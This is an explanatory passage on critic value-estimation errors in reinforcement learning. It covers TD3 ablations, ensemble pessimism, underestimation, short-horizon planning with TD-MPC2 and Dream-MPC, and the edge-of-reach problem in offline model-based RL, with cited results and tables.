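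Keeping each new policy close to the last one also limits how far the critic's targets shift. In *Error Controlled Actor-Critic Method to Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Chao and colleagues (2021) derived an upper bound on critic error that includes the size of this shift, and added a penalty on the KL divergence between successive policies. They also found smaller errors in experiments on simulated control tasks, which reducing the upper bound does not guarantee.

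To find out what each part of TD3 contributes, Fujimoto and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time. These are the average returns at the end of training, over ten runs of a million steps:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| No second critic | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning in place of the minimum | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
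| Double DQN in place of the minimum | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| No delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| No noise in the target | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

Taking the minimum made the largest difference on three of the four robots, and it raised the return almost fivefold on Ant. It did not help on HalfCheetah, where the Double DQN variant scored highest. Reducing overestimation therefore improved the policy on most of these tasks.

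### Larger ensembles and the degree of pessimism

The minimum of two critics is one setting of a more general rule, which lowers the average estimate according to how much the critics disagree:

pessimistic estimate = mean − β × standard deviation

If two critics give 10 and 14, their mean is 12 and their standard deviation is 2. Setting β = 1 then gives 10, the lower estimate, β = 0 gives the mean, and β = −1 gives 14, the higher estimate.

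The rule extends to any number of critics, whereas the minimum becomes more pessimistic as more are added. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, then on average the lowest of two estimates is 0.56 too low and the lowest of ten is 1.54 too low.

In *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, Soffair and Katz (2026) tested a stronger penalty than the plain minimum. They subtracted α times the standard deviation from the lowest estimate, which for two critics is equivalent to setting β = 1 + α. They added this penalty to TD3 and to soft actor-critic (SAC), which also takes the minimum of two critics and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Across six simulated robot tasks, α = 0.2 raised the average score by 18.5% over TD3 and 18.8% over SAC. With α = 1, the gains fell to 9% and 14%.

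They also ran REDQ, which has a larger ensemble and updates it more often. It averaged 6.6% below TD3 and 0.5% above SAC, so more critics and computation did not produce better policies here. However, the experiment used only five runs per setting and averaged each run's best score. Results also varied by task. With a penalty of α = 0.2, SAC's score on Ant fell from 6,300 to 4,500. For TD3, only the weakest penalty, α = 0.1, gave a statistically significant gain.

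### When the critic underestimates

Fujimoto and colleagues accepted that taking the minimum may cause underestimation, which they considered far preferable to overestimation. The actor avoids actions with low estimates, so its choices do not spread those errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, similarly reasons that underestimation may slow improvement, but overestimation can drive the actor towards actions that only appear to have high value.

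When an agent gathers its own data, the comparison is less one-sided, because the agent has little reason to try the actions it underrates. Suppose the best action is worth 5 but the critic values it at 3, while another action is worth 4 and the critic values it at 4. The agent chooses the second action and loses 1 each time. Unless it tries the first action at random, it gathers no data that would show the mistake.

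Saglam and colleagues compared TD3's value estimates with returns from 1,000 episodes on several simulated tasks. The estimates began above the true values and later fell below them. The gap kept growing on Ant as the policy improved, but levelled off on Humanoid and some other tasks.

Their remedy adds a third critic. It takes the higher of the first two critics' estimates, then uses the lower of that and the third critic's estimate. For three independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the result is 0.28 too low on average, half the bias of the two-critic minimum. In their tests, this made the underestimation negligible and improved on TD3's returns.

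Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, connect underestimation with poor data collection. They shrank SAC's actor to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights and kept the critics at full size. Both performance and the critics' estimates fell. A full-size actor trained on data from the small actors also did badly, which suggests that limited capacity was not the only problem.

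Replacing the minimum of the two critics with their mean or maximum often restored much of the lost performance. On one task, a hopping robot, small actors trained this way outperformed the full-size actor trained with the minimum. The evidence that the critics underestimated values is weaker, because the team compared their estimates with those of the full-size agent instead of with actual returns. A worse policy has a lower true value, so some of the drop in the estimates may have been accurate.

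The smallest actor generally improved when it learned from the full-size actor's experience for part of its training, but sometimes got worse when it relied on that experience throughout. Mastikhina and colleagues suspect that the cause is the tandem effect, in which an agent that learns only from another agent's behaviour performs worse than that other agent. This fits the view that an agent needs to test its own estimates.

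### Adjusting pessimism during training

If the mean estimate is already too low, subtracting a penalty can only increase the error. Nauman and colleagues show in their validation-buffer paper that a pessimistic critic can reach zero error everywhere only if the critics stop disagreeing or β falls to zero. Some disagreement remained throughout training on the benchmarks they examined. The best fixed setting also depended on the task, with a pessimistic agent doing much better on Humanoid and an optimistic one on Hopper.

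They therefore adjust β while the agent learns. A small share of the agent's experience goes into a validation buffer that neither the actor nor the critics train on. The method changes β to bring the pessimistic targets closer to the critics' mean estimates on those held-out records. Across 20 tasks with ten runs each, this improved performance over SAC by 48% with two training updates per environment step. With 16 updates per step and periodic resets of the networks, the gain was 27%. Holding out about 3% of the data gave most of the benefit, while holding out half did more harm than good.

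The adjustment assumes that the mean estimate is correct on average for recorded actions. If both critics share an error on those actions, the method does not detect it using the held-out records, because it compares the critics with their own estimates rather than with full returns.

Changing the network can reduce overestimation without any pessimism. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside each layer, which limits how large the critic's output can become for unfamiliar actions. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, built over 60 agents from combinations of such techniques and tested them on 14 tasks. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than taking the minimum of two critics did. Once an agent had this kind of regularisation or periodic resets, adding the two-critic minimum often made its performance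 worse. The benefit of layer normalisation varied by benchmark, as it was essential for controlling simulated dogs but did poorly on tasks with a robot arm.

### Online methods in 2025 and 2026

Two studies of simulated humanoid robots reached opposite conclusions about whether the minimum or the mean works better, probably largely because only the second used layer normalisation. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) trained without it and found that the minimum generally performed better, although the choice needed tuning for each task. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), published seven months later, added layer normalisation and found that the mean performed better. The simulated robots in the second study learned to walk in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, and policies trained this way also controlled a physical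 humanoid.

Both projects ran many simulations in parallel, up to thousands at a time. The first team suggested that this varied data keeps the training records closer to the current policy's behaviour, which makes bootstrapping more stable. Few physical systems can produce new data that fast, so the same critic may need more pessimism outside a fast simulator.

Other recent methods vary the bias over time or between states. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) starts training with targets based on the highest estimated value, accepts the resulting overestimation in exchange for faster early learning, and then moves towards targets based on the current policy. *ADDQ* (2025) argues that the correction must vary between states because uncertainty does, and sets it from the spread of the critic's predicted returns. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic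 Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses predicted spread, to give unreliable records less weight and to lower the value estimates.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still uses the minimum of two critics' estimates but tries to prevent disagreement between them from causing persistent underestimation. It penalises differences that are too large relative to the size of the values. Too strong a penalty would make the critics identical, and taking the minimum would then not reduce an error they share, so the method allows moderate differences.

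## Does a longer horizon make the critic's errors less harmful?

A longer horizon replaces part of the critic's estimate with rewards from more simulated steps. If the simulation is exact, this often reduces the harm from critic error, although the optimisation becomes harder. If the simulation is learned, each extra step adds simulation error. Planning also changes the data the critic learns from, which can leave the critic's mistakes uncorrected.

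### How quickly the critic loses weight

The truncated objective multiplies the terminal value by γ^H. The table shows this weight for γ = 0.99, and how much the score rises if the critic overestimates the last state's value by 10. The last column is based on an assumed 1% chance at each step that a learned model makes a mistake that spoils the rest of the simulated path.

| Steps (H) | Weight on the critic | Error in the score | Chance that the simulated path is spoiled |
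|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 6.1 | 39% |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 99% |

Planners with learned models often look only a few steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, going from one step to five lowers the weight on the critic's estimate only from 0.99 to 0.95, so discounting does little to reduce the effect of the critic's errors. Looking further ahead can still change the decision, because the planner counts more rewards and its plans end in different states.

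In the column of squares, with γ = 0.9 and a critic that valued square 1 at 1.11 instead of 0.81, the one-step planner moved between squares 1 and 2 forever. A two-step planner escapes this loop. From square 2, moving down twice reaches the goal and scores 0.90, and no two-move plan ends on square 1, so the critic's overestimate does not affect the choice.

A larger error makes the two-step planner fail in a different place. If the critic values square 1 at 1.30, moving up twice from square 3 scores 0.81 × 1.30 = 1.05, which is more than the 1 for stepping into the goal. The agent moves up to square 2, plans again, moves back down to square 3 and repeats.

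### Planning with a learned model

Engineers call this kind of planning model predictive control (MPC). Replanning after every action limits the damage from prediction errors, because each plan starts from an observed state. It helps less with critic errors, because every plan that ends before the task does relies on the same critic.

TD-MPC2, a leading method for simulated robots, learns its own model. One network compresses each observation into a list of numbers, and others predict the next such list, the reward, the value and a good action. The planner draws 512 sequences of three actions, some proposed by the policy network, and scores each with the truncated objective. It then shifts its sampling towards the best 64 and repeats, usually six times. Like any search for the highest score, this favours plans that end in states the value network overrates.

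### Training a policy through a simulator

A short horizon can also be used to train a policy. A differentiable simulator calculates how a small change in an action would affect rewards and later states, so training can follow the exact slope of the simulated rewards instead of estimating it from many trials. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues, 2022) introduced short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), a method of this kind.

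SHAC typically runs 64 copies of the simulation for 32 steps. It scores these runs with the truncated objective and adjusts the policy to raise the score. The critic then learns from the same runs, and the next 32 steps start where the last ones ended. Because the score includes the terminal value, any error in the critic's slope at the last state also affects the policy update.

The full tasks last up to 1,000 steps. To see why training over the full length fails, Xu and colleagues varied a single weight of a trained humanoid policy and plotted the result. Over 1,000 steps, the plot was jagged, with sudden jumps, and the gradient was larger than a million. Over 32 steps with a critic, the plot was smooth. The critic therefore stands in for later rewards and also makes the optimisation easier.

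Without the critic, the method failed to learn a reasonable policy on any of the four tasks tested. A longer window did not make up for the missing critic. On Ant, a four-legged robot, a method with 128-step windows and no critic learned to lean forward and stay still.

Xu and colleagues also trained SHAC on Ant with windows of 4 to 128 steps, keeping the amount of data per update the same. Returns were highest at 16 or 32 steps. Very short windows gave the critic poorer training targets, and long ones made the optimisation landscape jagged again. The policy trained and ran in the same simulator, so model error cannot explain the decline at 64 and 128 steps.

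Later work kept the windows short. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) used 8 steps for Ant and 32 for three other tasks when training from images. It also simplified the gradient by ignoring how an action changes later observations and, through them, later actions. In tests without images, the simplified version performed about as well as SHAC.

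### A worst-case bound

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* proves a limit on how much return an H-step planner can lose compared with the optimal policy. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, restate it as follows:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ^H) × (C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε_v)

C = ε_m × (R_max × Σ tγ^t + γ^H × H × V_max), with the sum running from t = 0 to H − 1

The terms are these:

- ε_v is the critic's largest error in any state, measured against the optimal value.
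- ε_m is the model's largest error in the probabilities of the next state.
- ε_p is the amount by which the planner's search falls short of the best plan.
- R_max and V_max are the highest possible reward and the highest possible critic estimate.
- C is the effect of model error over the H steps and on the terminal value.

Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards are between 0 and 1, V_max = 100, the search is perfect, the critic error is 10 and the model error is 0.001. The bound on the loss is then about 2,000 for a horizon of one step, 408 for five steps, 50 for fifty and 20 for five hundred. The first two bounds are uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100 here.

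Lin and colleagues also adapt the bound to critics that, like TD-MPC2's, estimate the value of the current policy instead of the optimal one. This multiplies the critic term by (1 + γ²)/(1 − γ)², or about 19,800 for γ = 0.99. At TD-MPC2's horizon of three steps, the bound then allows a loss of up to 1.3 million for each unit of critic error.

The bound also predicts the best horizon poorly. C grows with H, but the factor in front of it shrinks. When V_max = R_max/(1 − γ), as in this example, the two changes cancel exactly, and model error contributes 19.8 at every horizon. The critic's contribution keeps falling as H grows, so if the three errors stay fixed, the bound always improves with more steps. In experiments such as the one on Ant, performance instead peaks at an intermediate horizon.

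A worst-case bound must use the largest error in any state, even a state the agent never visits, and allow for errors that always favour the wrong plan. In practice, some errors are equal across plans, so they don't affect which plan the planner chooses. The errors also depend on the horizon H, because a planner that acts differently from the policy network changes the data from which the critic learns. A longer plan is harder to search for as well.

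### When the planner and the policy differ

TD-MPC2 contains two policies. The planner chooses the agent's actions, so it produces the data in the replay buffer. The policy network supplies the next action in the critic's training targets, so the critic learns to estimate that network's returns. If the two choose different actions, the targets rely on the critic's estimates for actions that the data barely covers.

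Lin and colleagues measured the result by running the policy network without the planner for 100 episodes and comparing its average discounted return with the critic's estimate for the starting states. They chose these states because errors from later states accumulate there.

| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| h1hand-slide | 61 | 746% |
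| h1hand-run | 61 | 2,159% |

In the last two tasks, a humanoid robot with two jointed hands has to walk over slopes or run. An overestimate of 2,159% means that the critic's estimate was more than 22 times the true value. The percentage may be this large partly because the true value was very low. In later tests in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), TD-MPC2's policy network scored 8 on the running task by itself and 136 with the planner. When a policy is this weak, an error can be a huge percentage of its true value even if it is moderate compared with a good policy's returns.

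Lin and colleagues use a six-state graph to show how planning can delay the correction of a critic's errors that normally comes from new interaction. Two of the states end the episode, and the critic's estimates for them are inaccurate. From a start on the left, a one-step planner always takes the route that earns a reward of 10. It never visits the other end state, so the estimate for that state stays wrong. From a start on the right, the same estimate leads the planner to the worse end state.

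For example, suppose there is no discounting, and the critic correctly values one of two end states at 5 but values the other at 7 when its true value is 1. From the left, the route to the first state also gives a reward of 10, so the scores are 15 and 7 and the planner chooses correctly. From the right, neither route gives any reward, so the scores are 5 and 7 and the planner chooses wrongly. An agent that relied only on the critic would have gone to the overrated state from the left as well, and would have corrected the estimate sooner.

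A start on the right would eventually expose the mistake, so the example shows a delay rather than a permanent failure. Lin and colleagues argue that the delay becomes serious because errors accumulate over training and push the two policies further apart. Their theorem bounds the performance gap between planner and policy, but under this bound each round of training can multiply the previous gap by (1 + γ^H)/(1 − γ^H). For a horizon of three steps and γ = 0.99, this factor is about 66. The theorem therefore allows rapid growth but doesn't show that it happens, and Lin and colleagues call the bound quite loose.

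Their measurements are stronger evidence. On h1hand-run, they compared planning horizons of one and three steps over two million training steps. With a one-step horizon, the critic's error grew almost linearly throughout training. With three steps, the error grew faster at first and then slowed, and the agent eventually earned higher returns. Both critics still overestimated heavily, so the longer horizon improved behaviour without making the critic accurate.

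### Training the policy to stay near the planner

TD-M(PC)², the method that Lin and colleagues propose, leaves the planner alone and changes how the policy network learns. The agent stores the planner's distribution over actions, μ, with each record. The policy π then maximises

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)

The middle term keeps the policy's actions varied. The last term favours actions that the planner was likely to take, much as constraints in offline learning favour actions in the dataset. The settings are α = 0.0001 and β = 1. The last term is off until the critic's estimates pass a small threshold, so that it does not hinder early exploration. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code.

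*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* had already described the mismatch in 2020, and addressed it by instead keeping the planner's action sequences close to the policy network's. Without that restriction, its agent learned poorly on a two-legged walking task. Lin and colleagues object that restricting the planner limits exploration.

With the team's own constraint, the critic's estimates came much closer to the measured returns on all four tasks in the table. The team also compared returns on 14 humanoid tasks, with five runs of two million steps each. The average final return, excluding a reaching task scored on a different scale, was more than double TD-MPC2's. On seven other tasks, the average improved only slightly. Returns improved clearly on three tasks with a simulated dog and stayed about the same on tasks with a simpler humanoid.

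The strength of the constraint hardly mattered on the two tasks where it was varied. Setting β to 0.05 gave similar returns, as did training the policy network only to imitate the planner. With imitation alone, the policy network cannot follow errors in the critic's slope, and the critic affects behaviour only through the planner. Most of the gain on these tasks therefore seems to come from avoiding unfamiliar actions.

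### Evidence that a few steps correct the critic

Other studies find that planning over a short horizon works well even with an imperfect critic. Hamze and colleagues, who tested the truck controller described earlier, cite Dimitri Bertsekas's result that planning one step ahead with an approximate terminal value is equivalent to one step of Newton's method on the Bellman equation. Newton's method improves a guess at an equation's solution, very quickly when the guess is already close. For example, if the guess for the square root of 2 is 1.5, one step gives 1.4167 and cuts the error from 0.086 to 0.002.

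The new planner's true value can therefore be much closer to optimal than the critic's estimate was. This isn't guaranteed when the initial estimate is bad, so the argument supports short planning only with a reasonable critic. The critic's stored estimates can also stay wrong while the planner makes good decisions.

*Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (Jordana, Kleff and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with known dynamics. The task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it in one go. With a learned terminal value, the total cost fell from 4.57 for a horizon of one step to 4.50 for ten and 4.41 for twenty.

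The experiments used no discounting, so the terminal value had full weight at every horizon. The improvement must have come from optimising more steps exactly and from ending the plans in different states. Training pushed the critic's estimate at the goal towards the known value of zero, so plans that ended nearer the goal may also have relied on better estimates. In a second task, a point had to move around an obstacle to a target. The point got round the obstacle when planning used the learned value, but otherwise got stuck in a corner of it.

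Lookahead has also helped with a learned model and no new data. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* took critics from two offline methods and added a planner when running the agent. Scores on a set of simulated robot tasks rose by an average of 16% for one method and 29% for the other. The score rose from 66 to 86 on one Hopper dataset but rarely moved by more than 1% on HalfCheetah. As safeguards, the planner stayed close to the learned policy and lowered the score of plans on which several learned models disagreed.

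### What Dream-MPC found

Spieler and Behnke's planner, Dream-MPC, searches much less than TD-MPC2's. It takes five action sequences from the policy network and improves each with a single step of gradient ascent. With a horizon of three, this requires 15 evaluations of the learned model per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2. Dream-MPC also lowers a plan's score when the five critics (two in some versions) disagree about it.

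They tested it with networks from TD-MPC2 and from BMPC, a 2025 variant whose policy network learns by imitating the planner. These are the average scores, with success rates for Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks:

| Benchmark | TD-MPC2, policy only | TD-MPC2, own planner | BMPC, policy only | BMPC, own planner | BMPC with Dream-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 367 | 657 | 706 | 711 | 725 |
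| HumanoidBench | 224 | 761 | 428 | 769 | 874 |
| Meta-World | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

TD-MPC2's policy network performs far worse than its planner on all three benchmarks, which confirms that the two behave differently. BMPC trains the policy network to imitate the planner, and this almost closes the gap on DeepMind Control. On Meta-World, BMPC's policy network did better alone than with either planner. Each result comes from three trained agents with ten test episodes each, and the HumanoidBench averages depend heavily on one reaching task with very large scores.

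Across all 24 tasks, Dream-MPC raised BMPC's average normalised score by 20.5%. With TD-MPC2's networks, it improved on the policy network but usually fell short of TD-MPC2's own planner. A light search stays close to the policy's proposals, so it reaches fewer unfamiliar actions but is also less likely to fix a weak proposal.

The penalty for disagreement contributed little to these test scores. Removing it changed BMPC's results only slightly on three of four tasks and improved the fourth. When Spieler and Behnke added the penalty to TD-MPC2's own planner, the HumanoidBench average dropped from 761 to 166, almost entirely because the score on the reaching task fell from 5,037 to 399.

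They also repeated the measurement of critic error on Dog Run, a harder task than the Dog-Trot that Lin and colleagues used. TD-MPC2 overestimated values at the start of training, though by less than in the earlier study, and underestimated them by the end. BMPC's errors were smaller. These results support the benefit of aligning the policy with the planner, but persistent overestimation does not seem to be a general result of planning.

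Training on a planner's data appears to improve the critic's estimates for good actions, even if it leaves errors about the policy network's own actions uncorrected. In another test, Spieler and Behnke used critics from differently trained TD-MPC2 agents to estimate the returns of BMPC's stronger policy. A critic trained without any planner gave nearly the same low estimate for every episode, which suggests that its training data contained no good behaviour. A critic trained with TD-MPC2's planner also underestimated the returns, but by much less.

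On the same task, episodes with larger critic errors had lower returns. The rank correlation was −0.74 for BMPC's policy network alone, −0.66 with BMPC's own planner and −0.59 with Dream-MPC. The weaker correlation with planning is consistent with replanning compensating for some errors. However, this evidence comes from one task, and a robot falling over may cause both a low return and a poor value estimate.

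### When more steps help

The truck study gives the clearest measurements at very short horizons. These are the costs per step for the planner with a learned terminal value, where lower is better:

| Horizon | Noisy sensors | Exact sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,475 | 883 |
| 2 | 585 | 257 |
| 3 | 329 | 1,015 |
| 4 | 979 | 300 |
| 5 | 1,872 | 2,178 |

Planning two steps ahead instead of one helped in both conditions. Beyond two steps, the results depend on rare events. With exact sensors, one crash in 100 episodes accounts for about two thirds of the cost at three steps. Costs also varied widely between episodes, so the tests do not show whether two, three or four steps are best. Longer plans relied on a traffic model in which other vehicles never change lanes, but its position errors were still small after five steps, so model error may not fully explain the rise in cost.

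The discount factor in that study was 0.98, so extending the horizon from one step to three lowered the critic's weight only from 0.98 to 0.94, while the cost with noisy sensors fell by 78%. Most of the gain must have come from the information in the extra steps, such as how a gap would develop if the truck did not brake.

With learned models, lengthening the horizon can stop helping while it is still fairly short. Spieler and Behnke found that longer horizons sometimes lowered BMPC's scores, and suggest that the model becomes inaccurate beyond the horizon used to train it. On a pendulum, planning gradients from a learned model became much noisier as the horizon grew, while the noise in gradients from the simulator stayed moderate.

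An extra step is most useful when it lets the plan include a decisive reward or failure, or when it ends the plan in a state whose value the critic estimates more accurately. Discounting the critic's error by one more step is rarely enough to justify it. With γ = 0.99 and a critic error of 10, going from five steps to six reduces the error in the score by less than 0.1, and a small mistake in one predicted reward can cancel that. Extra steps can do harm if they take the plan to states that appear only at the end of rollouts, on which the critic may not have been trained. If the critic is wrong because the planner and the policy act differently, training the policy to stay near the planner addresses the cause more directly than a longer horizon does.

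## What happens at states that truncated rollouts reach only at the last step?

The critic has to estimate the value of the state where a truncated rollout ends. If no rollout ever continues from that state, training keeps using the estimate without collecting any reward that could correct it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this can ruin training even when the simulation contains no errors.

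### Targets without updates

Offline model-based methods use a fixed dataset to learn a dynamics model, which simulates the environment, and then train a policy in that model. Many build on MBPO, the procedure from *When to Trust Your Model*. They start from states in the dataset, run the current policy in the model for k steps, and train an actor and a critic on the resulting transitions. They often keep k between 1 and 5 so that the model's errors don't compound.

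Researchers had treated offline model-based reinforcement learning as online learning in an approximate model of the environment. The agent can try any action in the model and find out that the critic overrates it, so only the model's errors seemed to need attention. Methods such as MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE therefore penalise the agent where the model is uncertain.

Each critic update changes the estimate at one state, s, using the estimate at the next state, s′. In a rollout of k steps, every state before the last serves as s in an update, but the last state serves only as s′. This is harmless if another rollout starts at that state or passes through it earlier, because the critic then trains on it. If no policy can reach the state in fewer than k steps, the critic never trains on it.

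Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach. Let ρ(s; t, π) be the probability density of being in state s after t steps under policy π, starting from the dataset. With deterministic transitions, s is edge-of-reach if

- ρ(s; k, π) > 0 for at least one policy π, and
- ρ(s; t, π) = 0 for every policy π and every t below k.

The paper's formal definition starts at t = 1, but the condition should also include t = 0, because the critic trains on starting states. If transitions are random, almost every state has some small chance of appearing early, so the definition uses a small probability threshold instead of zero.

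Their illustration has four states and two rollouts, one ending in C and the other in D. Suppose that rollouts last two steps and always start at A, and that the two are A → B → C and A → C → D. They give these updates:

| Transition | State whose estimate changes | State that supplies the target |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | A | B |
| B → C | B | C |
| A → C | A | C |
| C → D | C | D |

C is the last state of the first rollout, but the second rollout continues from it, so its estimate gets updates. D appears only in the right-hand column. Suppose there are no rewards, so every true value is zero, but the critic values D at 10. With γ = 0.99, the estimate for C becomes 9.9 and those for A and B become 9.8. The policy then heads for D, and further rollouts only repeat the same transitions. Three-step rollouts would let the agent act from D and correct the estimate, but they would reach any new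 states beyond D only at the last step.

If the values were stored in a table, the estimate for D would stay at 10 and the error would shrink slightly with each step back towards A. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so raising the estimate for C can also raise the one for D. Suppose the network's estimate for D is always 1.1 times its estimate for C. The target for C is then 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089 times the current estimate for C. After 100 updates that each move the estimate for C all the way to its target, both estimates are about 5,000 times as large as at the start. Training on transitions from D would bring both back down, but the data contains none.

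Offline methods without a dynamics model have a similar problem with actions. The next state is usually in their dataset, but the policy's action there may not be. A dynamics model largely removes that mismatch by letting the policy generate its own actions. However, short rollouts create a mismatch between the states used to compute targets and the states whose values are updated.

### Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics

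Sims and colleagues tested whether model errors were the only problem, in which case a perfect model should give the best results. They replaced the learned model with the simulator that had produced the data in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. On D4RL, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The "medium" data comes from a partly trained policy, the "mixed" data from that policy's training history, and the "medium-expert" data from a partly trained policy and an expert. The learned-model scores are those of MOBILE, the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

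| Dataset | Learned model | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

On Walker2d, performance collapsed on all three datasets. On HalfCheetah, it fell little except on the medium-expert data. The first version of the paper by Sims and colleagues also included data from random policies. On that data, the true dynamics gave 9.5 on Hopper and −0.4 on Walker2d, compared with 31.7 and 7.4 for MOPO with a learned model.

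Swapping in a perfect model removes both the model error and the penalty, because a perfect model has no uncertainty to penalise. The swap alone therefore cannot show whether the penalty had been countering model errors or something else. However, when the team trained with a learned model and no penalty on the Walker2d medium-expert data, the policy again did badly while its value estimates exploded. Both failures occurred with short rollouts and an unpenalised critic, but only the second involved model error.

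A further test on the same dataset blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the model became more accurate, even though its penalty strength was tuned.

Sims and colleagues conclude that all methods based on model uncertainty fail under the true dynamics, because without their penalties they become the same procedure. This conclusion may be too broad. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that MOReL can use rollouts of up to 500 steps. Even without its penalty, MOReL would rely far less on the critic than a method with five-step rollouts.

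The rewards in the simulated rollouts also count against model error as the main cause. Without a penalty, the critic's estimates rose above 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, a return of that size would need rewards of about 10⁸ per step. The average rewards were below 10 and no higher than the true ones:

| Dataset | Reward per step in the model | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
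| Hopper, mixed | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

This rules out inflated rewards as the source of the explosion. Training also failed with the true dynamics, so the failure does not require a model that predicts wrong next states which the critic overrates.

### Correcting 0.4% of states

Sims and colleagues tested the cause directly by building an environment in which they could calculate the correct values. The state is a point on a plane, and each action is a displacement added to it. Full episodes last 30 steps, but they trained the agent on 10-step rollouts that used the true dynamics and started from a small square in the middle. The edge-of-reach states form a band around the region that the agent can reach in nine steps.

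Performance improved for the first 25 epochs (rounds of data collection and training). Between epochs 25 and 160, the policy began to aim for untried states and actions that the critic overrated. After about epoch 160, its rollouts reached the edge, where it could collect no corrective data, and the value estimates grew without limit. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point on the edge, regardless of the rewards.

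The team then repeated the training but replaced the critic's estimates with the correct values at edge-of-reach states only. These were 0.4% of the states used in training, yet the value estimates stayed stable and the policy learned the task. So in this environment, errors at edge-of-reach states caused the collapse. The evidence from D4RL is less direct, because the correct values for a walking robot's edge-of-reach states are hard to obtain.

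Only a small share of states is affected because the policy has to travel to the edge before the problem becomes severe. Averaging the critic's error over all training states could therefore miss the problem early on. It would be more informative to check the last states of rollouts separately, for example by continuing some rollouts in the model and comparing the rewards with the critic's estimates.

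### Reach-Aware Value Learning

Correct values are not available in practice, so Sims and colleagues propose Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), which instead lowers the estimates at unfamiliar states. Like TD3, it uses the minimum of the critics' estimates in the target, but it has more than two critics. Their estimates tend to be similar at states where they have trained and to differ elsewhere, so taking the minimum lowers the target most at edge-of-reach states. An extra term in the training loss keeps the critics from becoming too similar. In the two-dimensional environment, the estimates differed much more at edge-of-reach states than at states reached earlier, and RAVL performed about as well as the version with corrected values. On D4RL, it needed ten critics for every dataset except one, which needed 30.

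RAVL takes the minimum over critics and the extra term from EDAC, an offline method without a dynamics model. In EDAC, the critics' estimates differ on actions missing from the dataset, so taking the minimum keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour. In RAVL, the current policy also produces the training actions, and the estimates differ mainly because states are unfamiliar. The policy can therefore move further from recorded behaviour. On the medium and mixed HalfCheetah data, RAVL scored 78.7 and 74.9, compared with 65.9 and 61.3 for EDAC.

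With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 over the nine datasets in the first table, while the unpenalised procedure averaged 38.5. Both used the same kind of dynamics and short rollouts, so this is good evidence that the failure came from the value estimates. With learned models, RAVL averaged 93.8 and MOBILE 96.7, so correcting the critic worked about as well as penalising model uncertainty. However, the team retuned the extra term for the true dynamics, which a user with only a fixed dataset could not do by testing policies in the real environment.

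The older penalties were designed for a different problem, but they may have worked partly because they also lowered values at edge-of-reach states. These states tend to be far from the dataset, where a dynamics model's predictions are usually less certain. Sims and colleagues found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's critics. The two measures therefore overlap, but the correlations are too weak to show that the penalties worked only by lowering values at the edge.

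The results from images are less decisive. On V-D4RL, a version of the benchmark in which agents see only pixels, RAVL averaged 37.6 and Offline DreamerV2, the method it modified, averaged 35.5. Scores varied widely between runs, and RAVL did worse on both mixed datasets. RAVL still included the penalty for model uncertainty in these tests, because removing the penalty lowered performance.

### Values of states that do not exist

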